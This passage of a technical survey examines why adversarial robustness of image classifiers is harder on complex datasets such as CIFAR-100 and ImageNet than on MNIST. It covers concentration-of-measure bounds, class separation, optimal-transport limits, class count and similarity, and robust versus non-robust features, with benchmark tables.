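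The volume would shrink exponentially with the number of pixel values even if λ stayed constant. Because λ rises with resolution on all three datasets, the volume shrinks even faster. For VegSeed at 96×96 pixels, the typical side of the box is about 0.05.

A class that fits inside a box of volume e^(−λn) must have a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere. Let γ be the mean squared change to a pixel value, so that ε² = nγ. Even with the lowest possible U, the theorem's guarantee becomes

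1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ))

For large n, this is positive only if πγ is at least about as large as λ. The attacks in the study typically needed a γ between one millionth and one ten-thousandth, which makes πγ at most about 0.0003, thousands of times smaller than any λ in the table. The most robust network in the study classified 64×64 VegSeed images, and a γ of about 0.00067 was enough to fool it on 90% of those it got right. Even there, πγ is only 0.002 while λ is 1.82, so the theorem gives no information about these images.

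At γ = 0.0001, the theorem would require each pixel to vary independently over about 99.97% of the range from black to white. Only random noise looks like that. Under the usual budgets, the requirement would be about 99.7% of the range for CIFAR-10, 99.9% for ImageNet and 75% for MNIST. The requirement is lowest for MNIST because its attacker is so strong, but MNIST doesn't meet it either, since its border pixels are black in almost every digit.

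Images might even lie on a surface in the cube with no volume, which would make U infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel to give the class some volume, then attacking the noisy images. This makes U finite but doesn't make it small, because noise of up to 8/255 in either direction guarantees only that each pixel covers about 6% of its range.

The measured values of λ are rough. A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless the class has more than n images, and a 96×96 colour picture has 27,648 pixel values. VegSeed has only 300 images per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made up to 100 altered copies of each picture by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, which gave at least 30,000 images per class. They describe the copies as a numerical device, not a fair sample of the class. With barely more images than dimensions,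 the method tends to underestimate the box's width in its narrowest directions, which may explain some of the rise from 0.80 to 2.91. An error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion about the theorem, because λ would have to fall to a thousandth of its measured value or less.

A small volume does not guarantee robustness either. At 64×64 pixels, ResynthDB's classes have the highest λ of the three datasets, yet the networks trained on it were the easiest to fool, even with adversarial training. Its ten AI generators worked from the same prompts, so the classes are small but nearly coincide. λ is 1.87 for the whole dataset, close to the 2.02 for an average class, while in VegSeed the two values are further apart, at 1.35 and 1.82.

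### When a robust classifier must exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out how volume and distance between classes combine. They scale images to fit inside a ball of radius 1 and call a class concentrated if all but a small share of its images fit into a region of volume at most C · e^(−nε), where C is a constant and ε is the attacker's ℓ2 budget. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localized, to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

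Pal and colleagues proved that robustness requires localization, meaning that a large share of a class's images lie in a tiny region of the input space. If a classifier has a robust error of at most δ, at least one class must have a fraction 1 − δ or more of its images in such a region. If all K classes are equally common, every class must have a fraction of at least 1 − Kδ in such a region. For ten classes and a robust error of 1%, that means at least 90% of each class's images.

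The proof uses the same geometry as the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, but in reverse. A robustly classified image must lie more than ε inside the region with its label. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface, so removing a layer of thickness ε leaves very little. If most images of a class are robustly classified, they must fit into that small remaining volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball from 1 to 0.99 in 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.99^3,072 of its volume, about one part in 25 trillion.

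Localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore also limit how much of each class can lie near another class's region. Suppose each class has a region that contains all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share τ of its images lie within 2ε of another class's region. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + τ. It gives each region's label to every point within ε of that region and no other.

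They illustrate this on a sphere with two equally common classes. Class 1 lies within a distance of 0.1 of a point P, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 grows without limit towards P, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues puts no limit on robustness here. A flat cut around P separates the classes robustly. In high dimensions, nearly all of class 2 lies about a quarter of the way around the sphere from P, so moving the cut further from P leaves a wide margin on both sides.

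To show that real photographs meet the second condition, researchers would have to know every image that could belong to a class, but they can only measure distances between the images they have.

### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest of these distances is the class separation. If it is more than twice the attacker's budget, the attacker cannot turn images from two different classes into the same picture, so a classifier could in principle get every attacked image right.

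Yang and colleagues used smaller budgets than usual on two datasets, 0.1 for MNIST and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet, which contains only some of ImageNet's classes. The table compares their distances with the usual budgets instead.

| Dataset | Class separation (ℓ∞) | Twice the usual budget | Separation divided by twice the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.600 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.063 | 3.4 |
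| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.031 | 5.7 |

The classes are far enough apart on all three datasets. MNIST has the least room to spare and Restricted ImageNet has the most, the opposite of what we would expect if class separation explained why MNIST is easier to defend. Distances from test images to training images of other classes are slightly larger, at 0.812, 0.220 and 0.224.

Large photographs easily meet the condition of class separation in ℓ∞, because two photographs are at least 0.18 apart if just one of their many thousands of pixel values differs by that much. The full ImageNet has more images and classes than the restricted version, and adding images can reduce but never increase the distance between the closest pair. Restricted ImageNet already contains three pairs of duplicate pictures and two very noisy images that Yang and colleagues treat as exceptions. No classifier can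 get both copies of a picture right if they have different labels, but such cases are too rare to matter for robust accuracy.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates the lowest robust error any classifier could have on a given set of images from two classes. The calculation accounts for how many images are close to the other class, not only the closest pair.

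1. Take k images from each class.
2. Link two images of different classes if they are at most 2ε apart. The attacker can then change both into the same picture, halfway between them, and a classifier can label that picture correctly for only one of the two.
3. Find the largest number of linked pairs, M, that can be formed without using any image twice.
4. Every classifier makes at least M mistakes on the 2k images, so its robust error is at least M/(2k). Some classifier achieves exactly this error.

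This is a problem in optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Here, the penalty for matching two images is 0 if they are within 2ε of each other and 1 otherwise.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes: the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the lowest possible error stayed at zero until ε was almost 0.5 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and until 0.2 on CIFAR-10, more than six times CIFAR-10's usual budget. Adversarial training worked up to 0.4 on MNIST and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. Published defences for CIFAR-10 had reached only about 0.1, so distance between classes did not limit them.

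The ℓ2 results support the same conclusion. CIFAR-10 needed a much larger budget than the other two datasets before the best possible classifier did no better than guessing, so its classes were further apart. But adversarial training stopped working at a budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. Some of the greater distance between CIFAR-10's classes arises because its images have about four times as many pixel values, which roughly doubles ℓ2 distances if the typical difference per value stays the same.

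These calculations are exact for the sampled images but only approximate for the full classes. A larger sample would contain more close pairs, so the true lowest error could be above zero. The results also cover only two classes at a time, and with more classes, each image has more neighbours with a different label.

### An estimate for imperfect classifiers

Real classifiers make some mistakes even without an attack, and an attacker can exploit this by moving correctly classified images into the regions that the classifier mislabels. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much damage this must do. Suppose a classifier mislabels a region that contains 5% of all images. An attack succeeds on every image within ε of this region. If images were concentrated like points on a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all of them would be that close,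 no matter which 5% the classifier mislabels.

To find a well-placed region, Mahloujifar and colleagues grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters and put a box around each cluster. They treated everything more than ε from every box as the region of mistakes. The attack cannot reach images inside the boxes, only those between the boxes and the region of mistakes. They adjusted the number and size of the boxes to leave as few images as possible within reach, then checked the result on test images.

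The table compares their regions with the 2017 networks of Mądry and colleagues, at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Region: error without attack | Region: error under attack | 2017 network: error without attack | 2017 network: error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

The network was within 2.4 percentage points of the estimate on MNIST but almost 24 points short on CIFAR-10. Concentration can't explain the gap on CIFAR-10, because Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region of similar size that leaves far fewer images open to attack.

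The region's error under attack is higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but this doesn't establish that complex images have a worse limit. The search only shows that a region at least this good exists, and a better one could have lower error. A few dozen boxes may also fit clusters of photographs less well than clusters of digits. The two datasets differ in their error without attack too.

Later progress on CIFAR-10 fits the view that the 2017 network was far from any limit. Mahloujifar and colleagues found 18.13% error under attack for a region with 5.94% error without attack. The best model on RobustBench now has 6.3% error without attack and 26.3% under attack, only about eight points above that estimate.

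The estimate for Fashion-MNIST is similar, at a much larger perturbation budget. At ε = 0.3, a region with 6.13% error without attack had 18.87% error under attack. The Fashion-MNIST network that Ding and colleagues trained, apparently at the same budget, had 34.7% error under attack, but its error without attack was also three times the region's.

### A robust classifier may exist but be hard to learn

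Yang and colleagues proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a simple rule resists every change smaller than r. The rule measures the distance from the image to every class and picks the nearest. An attacked image is less than r from its own class and therefore more than r from every other class, so the rule gives the right label.

The rule requires knowing every image that belongs to each class, including images that nobody has taken yet. With only a training set, a new image of a cat may be much closer to a known horse than to any known cat. The proof therefore shows that a robust classifier exists but not how to find it, and the same is true of the results of Pal et al. and Mahloujifar et al.

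*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that robust classifiers can exist but be extremely hard to learn. It constructs a family of artificial two-class problems, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. The sign of one coordinate always gives the label, so standard learning is easy, and a linear classifier that uses this coordinate reaches 100% clean accuracy. But an attacker can change that sign. A robust classifier has to use the other coordinates, whose signs the attacker can't change, and the learning algorithm has to infer from the training examples how those coordinates determine the label. Averaged over the family, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, while guessing would give 50%.

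Real photographs are surely more regular than these artificial problems, since networks learn to classify many of them robustly. But the results of Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show a milder form of the same difficulty. Their adversarially trained network reached about 93% robust accuracy on its training images and 43.5% on test images, under ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031. A similar network on MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, reached 99.9% and 97.2%. The CIFAR-10 network could therefore represent a function that is robust around nearly all of its 50,000 training photographs, but that robustness mostly failed to carry over to new ones.

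## The number of classes and how similar they are

An MNIST classifier chooses among ten classes, while an ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. Having more classes can lower robust accuracy in several ways. An attacker has more wrong classes to aim for and has to reach only one of them. The classes are also more alike, so a smaller change may be enough to confuse two of them. If the dataset doesn't grow with the number of classes, the network also has fewer training images of each class.

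Adding classes can make an attack easier, especially when the new classes resemble the image's true class. For a given network and image, each wrong class has a distance, the length of the smallest change that produces that label. The attacker needs only the shortest distance, which is the smallest of nine when there are ten classes and of 999 when there are 1,000. If the other distances stay the same, adding a class can lower this minimum but never raise it. Adding "airplane" to a list of dog breeds would hardly help someone attacking a picture of a beagle, but adding "basset hound" might.

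### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come close to a controlled comparison because they have the same image size, number of training images and usual budget of 8/255. RobustBench lists several training recipes with results on both. The pairs below all use WideResNet-70-16, a wide convolutional network with 70 layers.

| Images added to the training set | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Clean gap (points) | Robust gap (points) |
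|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% | 60.86% | 30.03% | 24.4 | 27.1 |
| Extra photographs (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% | 69.15% | 36.88% | 22.0 | 29.0 |
| 1 million synthetic (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% | 63.56% | 34.64% | 25.0 | 29.6 |
| 50 million synthetic (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% | 75.22% | 42.66% | 18.0 | 28.0 |

In the 2023 pair, robust accuracy is 28 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images is already 18 points lower. The other ten points come from the attack, which lowers accuracy by 32.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.6 points on CIFAR-10.

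This split depends on the training. Without added images, the attack accounts for only 2.7 points of the 27.1-point gap. Between the first row and the last, the mistakes caused by the attack fell from 28.2 to 22.6 points on CIFAR-10 but rose slightly on CIFAR-100, from 30.8 to 32.6. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 still improved because the networks made fewer ordinary mistakes. The robust gap stayed between 27 and 30 points, so better training has raised robust accuracy on both datasets by about the same amount.

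The comparison isn't fully controlled, because CIFAR-100 has 500 real training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000. The number of images per class can't be the whole explanation, though. The 2023 CIFAR-100 network also had about 500,000 synthetic images per class, and its robust accuracy was still 14 points below that of the 2020 CIFAR-10 network, which had only the 5,000 real ones. The shortage of real images may still explain much of the difference, since the program that generated the synthetic images learned from only 500 real photographs of each class.

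### Experiments that vary the number of classes

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained networks on increasing numbers of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, starting with the first few classes and adding the rest in order. They measured robustness only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes couldn't directly lower the score. Robustness tended to fall on all three datasets as the number of classes grew, though not smoothly.

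All of these networks had standard training, so the experiment shows that more classes make an undefended network easier to fool. It did not test whether more classes make adversarial training less helpful. The total number of training images also grew with the number of classes.

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) measured robustness to FGSM on MNIST as the number of classes grew from two digits to ten. One version of the experiment used every available image, so each class kept roughly 6,000. The other fixed the total at 10,000, so the number per class fell from 5,000 to 1,000. Robustness declined in both versions. The decline in the first can't come from having fewer images per class, because that number stayed about the same.

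They chose MNIST because clean accuracy stays high however many digits the network has to tell apart. But they too used standard training, and they added the digits in numerical order. The first network only had to separate 0 from 1, which look very different, and the last digit added was 9, which looks like both 4 and 7. Adding classes in many random orders would show how much of the decline comes from the number of classes and how much from adding a class that closely resembles an existing one.

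### The best possible classifier with more than two classes

Bhagoji and colleagues used optimal transport to calculate the lowest possible robust error for two classes at a time. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) extended this calculation to any number of classes in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*. They allow the classifier to assign labels at random, with probabilities that depend on the image.

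1. For each training image v, let q_v be the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst permitted change.
2. Find every set of images, all from different classes, that the attacker can turn into one and the same picture.
3. The classifier's probabilities for that picture add up to 1, so the values of q_v in each such set can add up to at most 1.
4. Choose the values of q_v that satisfy all these limits and have the highest average. One minus this average is the lowest possible robust error.

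If an attacker can make any two of three equally common images from different classes identical, but not all three at once, the classifier can still give each image a q of 1/2. The error is then 1/2, the same as with just two images that can be made identical. If all three can be made identical, their q values can add up to at most 1, and the error rises to 2/3. An extra class therefore makes the problem harder in a new way only when three or more images can all be made identical.

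On real images this hardly matters. For all ten CIFAR-10 classes at an ℓ2 budget of 3, six times the usual one, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million sets of three images and 10 million sets of four. Including these sets didn't change the calculated limit, which depended only on pairs of images. Most of the difficulty came from a few pairs of classes. On MNIST these were 4 and 9, and 7 and 9. On CIFAR-10 they were bird and deer, followed by bird and frog, and deer and frog.

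On CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error was zero at budgets of 1 and 2, while the best networks with proven robustness had errors of 60% and 80%. So at these budgets, having ten classes instead of two does not limit robustness, at least for the training images.

Trained networks can do much worse than the best possible classifier. Dai and colleagues took 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships and trained a network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalizes the network when an attack changes its output. At a budget where the best possible error was close to zero, the network's error was about 60% on the images it had trained on, compared with 67% for guessing. Earlier work with two classes had found a much smaller gap, and Dai and colleagues concluded that robust training has more trouble fitting the data when there are more classes. Larger networks helped only at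 the smallest budget tested.

That conclusion fits the results but rests on comparing separate studies. Dai and colleagues calculated limits for three and ten classes and approximate limits for CIFAR-100, but they did not add classes one at a time while holding everything else fixed. They also used large perturbation budgets. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training at the usual ℓ∞ budget fits CIFAR-10's training images; it fails mainly on new images.

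### What it means for classes to be similar

Birds and deer are at the top of the list, although people rarely confuse them. The calculation measures distance between pixel values, and a small bird and a small deer against similar backgrounds may be close by that measure. Two terriers of different breeds can be far apart in pixel values because they stand in different poses and places, even if the breeds differ only in the ears and coat. A network has to detect those details to tell the breeds apart, and a small change to the image may be enough to disturb them.

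Li and colleagues tested a rough version of this idea. They built three datasets, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class, and trained a ResNet-50 on each. In the first, the classes were photo-editing styles, so the same photograph appeared in every class. The second had 11 ordinary ImageNet classes. In the third, the classes were random noise in 11 non-overlapping bands of brightness. Against FGSM attacks, the network trained on brightness bands was the most robust and the one trained on editing styles the least. When the researchers made the bands overlap, robustness fell.

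All three datasets had the same number of classes and the same number of images per class, so neither can explain the difference. The order of the datasets agrees with the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them. But these networks had standard training too, and recognizing an editing style differs from recognizing an object in other ways besides this ratio.

Results on photographs from a defence called DiffPure hint that accuracy suffers more when classes are numerous and similar. DiffPure adds noise to an image to mask the attack, then removes the noise with an image generator before an ordinary network classifies the result. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), this method classified about 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 39% of clean CIFAR-100 images, compared with 78% for a network without the defence. The paper suggests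 that in such small pictures, a little noise destroys the details that separate closely related classes. The CIFAR-100 test used only 128 images, but the loss is far too large to be due to chance.

### Merging ImageNet's similar classes

Restricted ImageNet removes most of these fine distinctions. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues created it for *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) because adversarial training on all of ImageNet was so difficult. They kept only certain animals and merged them into broad groups. They mention eight groups in the text but list nine in their table: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The "dog" group alone combines 118 ImageNet classes.

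*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports results for both versions of ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and an ℓ2 budget of 3 for each. The attack was PGD with 20 steps, and increasing this to 100 made little difference.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robustness gain (points) |
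|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 98.01% | 92.39% | 81.91% | 77.2 |
| Full ImageNet | 76.13% | 57.90% | 35.16% | 35.0 |

The robustness gain is more than twice as large on Restricted ImageNet as on full ImageNet. Both datasets contain large colour photographs with many intermediate pixel values, so input dimension and pixel values can't explain the difference. Robust accuracy is 46.8 points higher on Restricted ImageNet. Of this gap, 21.9 points are the difference in clean accuracy between the networks with standard training. Another 12.6 arise because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more on full ImageNet, and the last 12.3 because the attack also lowers accuracy more there.

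Restricted ImageNet differs from full ImageNet in more than its labels. It contains 203 of the original classes and leaves out about 800, including all the vehicles, tools and furniture. Merging classes also gives each label more training images, from about 4,000 for frogs to about 150,000 for dogs, compared with at most 1,300 per class in full ImageNet. The merged groups are very uneven in size. With equal numbers of test images per original class, 58% of the test images would be of dogs, so a program that always answered "dog" would score 58% under any attack.

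Another way to use the groups is to merge the predictions of a network trained on all 1,000 classes. Replacing each predicted class with the group that contains it can't lower robust accuracy on the same images. Every image that the network still classifies correctly under attack also gets the correct group, and a beagle misclassified as a basset hound now counts as correct.

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* scored existing networks on the nine groups at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The same networks' scores on full ImageNet come from the collection by Croce and colleagues.

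| Network | Full ImageNet, clean | Full ImageNet, robust | Nine groups, clean | Nine groups, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness library | 62.56% | 29.22% | 87.11% | 53.12% |
| *Fast is better than free* | 55.62% | 26.24% | 83.98% | 46.88% |

A ResNet-50 typically scores near 30% on full ImageNet at this budget. A later network, from *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023), reached 33.63% under 50-step PGD.

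Moving from the full set of ImageNet classes to nine groups raised robust accuracy by more than 20 points without any new training. Almost all of the improvement came from fewer mistakes on unattacked images. For the first network, the attack caused 34.0 points of error on the groups, about the same as the 33.3 points on full ImageNet. For the second network, it caused more error on the groups than on full ImageNet.

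These numbers probably understate how robust the networks are on broad groups. The test averaged the logits of all the classes in each group instead of using the group of the top-scoring class, so for a picture of a beagle, one high score was averaged with 117 lower ones. An attacker can exploit this even when the network's first choice would still have been a dog. On a random sample of the test set, always answering "dog" would probably have done better under attack than either network. The test also used only 256 images, so the standard error is about three points.

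### Detailed labels can make training better

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that training on broad labels can backfire, even if broad groups are easier to defend. Its artificial images each have d values and fall into k clusters. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and have length √d. Some clusters belong to one class and the rest to the other, as breeds would if the two classes were dogs and cats.

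They proved that when a two-layer network is trained in the standard way on only the two broad labels, each of its units learns roughly the average of the cluster centres in one class. These averages are enough to classify clean images, but they are easy to attack. A simple classifier might compare the image with the two averages, where each class has half of the k clusters. The attacker subtracts a fraction 1/k of every centre in the right class and adds the same fraction of every centre in the wrong one. Together, these small changes cancel the classifier's evidence for the right class. Because the centres are at right angles to each other, the combined change has length √(d/k). With 100 clusters, that is a tenth of the length of a single centre.

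A network trained with a separate label for each cluster learns the individual centres instead. Merging its outputs into two classes gives a classifier that withstands changes of length proportional to √d, however many clusters there are. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on all ten labels were also more robust at a two-class task than networks trained on only two labels. Both were trained on the same images, so the difference came from the more detailed labels.

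This separates two effects that the benchmarks combine: learning many labels can help a network become robust, but having to get the exact label right under attack makes the test harder. The theorem covers only standard training, so it remains open how much learning many labels helps an adversarially trained network on ImageNet.

CIFAR-100 would be a good dataset for testing how the number and similarity of classes affect adversarial training. Its 100 classes already form 20 groups of five, such as aquarium fish, flatfish, ray, shark and trout. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses these groups as coarse labels. Researchers could adversarially train one network on the 20 groups and another on the 100 classes, with the same images and budget, then score both on the groups.

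### Random targets and inflated scores

Early ImageNet papers often avoided the problem of similar classes by using targeted attacks with random targets. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong label, which these papers drew at random from the other 999. The reasoning was that making a network confuse one terrier with another is easy and fairly harmless, whereas a random target is usually unrelated to the correct class, such as a teapot for a picture of a terrier.

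Testing a network with random-target attacks instead of untargeted ones makes it look much more robust. Suppose that an attacker can push a picture of a beagle into only ten other classes, all of them dogs. An untargeted attack always succeeds. An attack on a random target succeeds only if the target is one of those ten, which happens about 1% of the time. If every picture were like this one, the network would have a robust accuracy of 0% against untargeted attacks and 99% against random-target attacks. The difference is smaller on a dataset with only ten classes, because even a single class within reach would be the target one time in nine.

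Some evaluations of targeted attacks count how often the network keeps the correct label, not how often the attacker reaches the target. This lowers the robustness score, because an attack that aims for "teapot" and misses may still change the label to "basset hound". The score still can't be lower than under the best untargeted attack, which searches for the easiest mistake.

Later work moved to untargeted attacks, usually with smaller budgets. For example, *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) uses them on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, following an earlier paper. AutoAttack's results are also effectively untargeted, because reaching any of its nine target classes counts as a success.

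AutoAttack tries nine target classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 99 on CIFAR-100 and nine of 999 on ImageNet, so it could miss an easier target when there are many classes. There is little sign of this on CIFAR-100, where MALT, a newer attack that chooses its targets differently, lowered the best network's robust accuracy only from 42.67% to 42.66%.

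## Why robust features are harder to learn from complex images

A classifier can use anything in an image that helps to predict the label, including faint patterns that people never notice. Adversarial training discourages it from relying on patterns that an attacker can reverse with a perturbation of the allowed size. This should reduce accuracy on clean images only slightly for MNIST, where large strokes are enough to identify a digit, and more for ImageNet, where some classes differ mainly in texture and detail. Experiments confirm that photographs contain many such patterns and that adversarially trained networks rely on them less. But this explains the loss of clean accuracy better than the mistakes caused by attacks.

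### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. They scale f to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and label two classes y = +1 and y = −1.

- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is greater than zero, so that its sign tends to match the label.
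- A feature is robust if E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] is greater than zero, so that it still predicts the label after the worst permitted change.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if the first average is positive but the attacker can make the second one negative.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation budget, not on whether people can see the feature. A feature that is robust at 4/255 may not be at 8/255. Standard training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both lower the loss on unmodified images.

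### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a simple artificial problem in which a classifier can't be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, of order 1/√d.

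With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03y. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

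Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The average now has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature still scores 95%.

A cleverer combination of features can't escape this conflict. Suppose a classifier is wrong on only 1% of clean examples.

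1. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples. Even if all the classifier's mistakes are among them, it gets at least four fifths of them right, by trusting the weak features over the strong one.
2. In the other 95%, the strong feature is right. The attacker reverses the weak features, so these examples now look exactly like clean examples of the other class in which the strong feature is wrong.
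3. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so it gives at least four fifths of the attacked examples the wrong label. It gets at most a fifth of 95% right, which is 19%.
4. To also get attacked examples right when the strong feature is wrong, it would have to make clean mistakes where the strong feature is right. That would use up its 1% allowance for much less gain.

A classifier with a clean error of e has a robust accuracy of at most e · p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, 76% when it is 96%, and 95% when it is 95%. More training data wouldn't raise this limit, because the limit comes from the distribution of the examples.

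Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for slightly larger η, standard training of a linear classifier on this problem gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. They also proved that adversarial training with a budget of at least 2η gives every weak feature a weight of zero, because an attacker can use each one to lower the score by more than the feature raises it on average. Clean and robust accuracy are then both p.

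### Strokes, textures and the size of the loss

In this model, adversarial training reduces accuracy only slightly if the strong feature is almost always right. MNIST seems close to this case. Ink and background differ by nearly the full range of pixel values, more than three times the perturbation limit of 0.3, and the strokes almost determine the digit. For many ImageNet classes, p is probably lower. A dog's outline may survive an attack that changes each pixel by four brightness levels, but the texture of its coat, which helps identify the breed, is faint enough for the same attack to alter.

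The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy is consistent with robust features being harder to learn from complex images. Tsipras and colleagues found that on MNIST, adversarial training did not lower clean accuracy at a budget of 0.1 and lowered it by 1.9 points at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points at 2/255 and 12.6 points at 8/255.

Even MNIST has non-robust features. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5 from 7, with each pixel as a feature. The standard classifier gave weight to pixels barely correlated with the label. With adversarial training at a budget of 0.2, the classifier ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. The sum of its absolute weights fell from 41.1 to 13.7, so an attacker could shift its score by only a third as much. On the training images, robust accuracy rose from 13.7% to 76.1%, and clean accuracy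 fell from 98.4% to 94.1%. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels gave an even more robust classifier.

### Training on robust or non-robust features alone

Because nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the fragile ones by hand, Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to build new versions of the CIFAR-10 training set. For the robust version, they used an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered its pixels until its activations in the network's last feature layer matched those of the training image. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. The altered image should contain the features that the robust network uses, while its other features should be unrelated to the label. They built the non-robust version the same way, but with a standard network.

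| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Standard, non-robust version | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Standard, robust version | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

With standard training, changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller perturbation budget. The features in the training data therefore affect robustness, though adversarial training still gave far higher robust accuracy.

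A second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify real photographs.

1. Take a training image and choose a wrong class for it, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
2. Make a small adversarial change so that a standard network assigns the image to that class.
3. Label the image with the wrong class. To a person, it is now simply mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on these images in the standard way, then test it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

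| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person would say that every training image for the new networks was mislabelled, except where the random label happened to match the original class. The networks still learned to recognize real photographs, and they could learn this only from the adversarial changes. The last row is stronger evidence because random labels can allow networks to learn a little from robust features, whereas using the next class as the label makes those features consistently indicate the wrong answer. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the changes, accuracy on the same test was only 5.8%.

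The high scores on Restricted ImageNet suggest that large photographs are rich in non-robust features. They don't show that MNIST has fewer, because Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment only on Restricted ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with a different perturbation budget for each. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical images, using adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 to make networks ignore non-robust features.

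In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the mislabelled images again learned to recognize real ones, with an accuracy of 62.0% when the labels were random and 33.4% when each image was labelled as the next class. But networks trained on the robust training set resisted only weak attacks. Their robust accuracy was 42.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training reached 61.6%.

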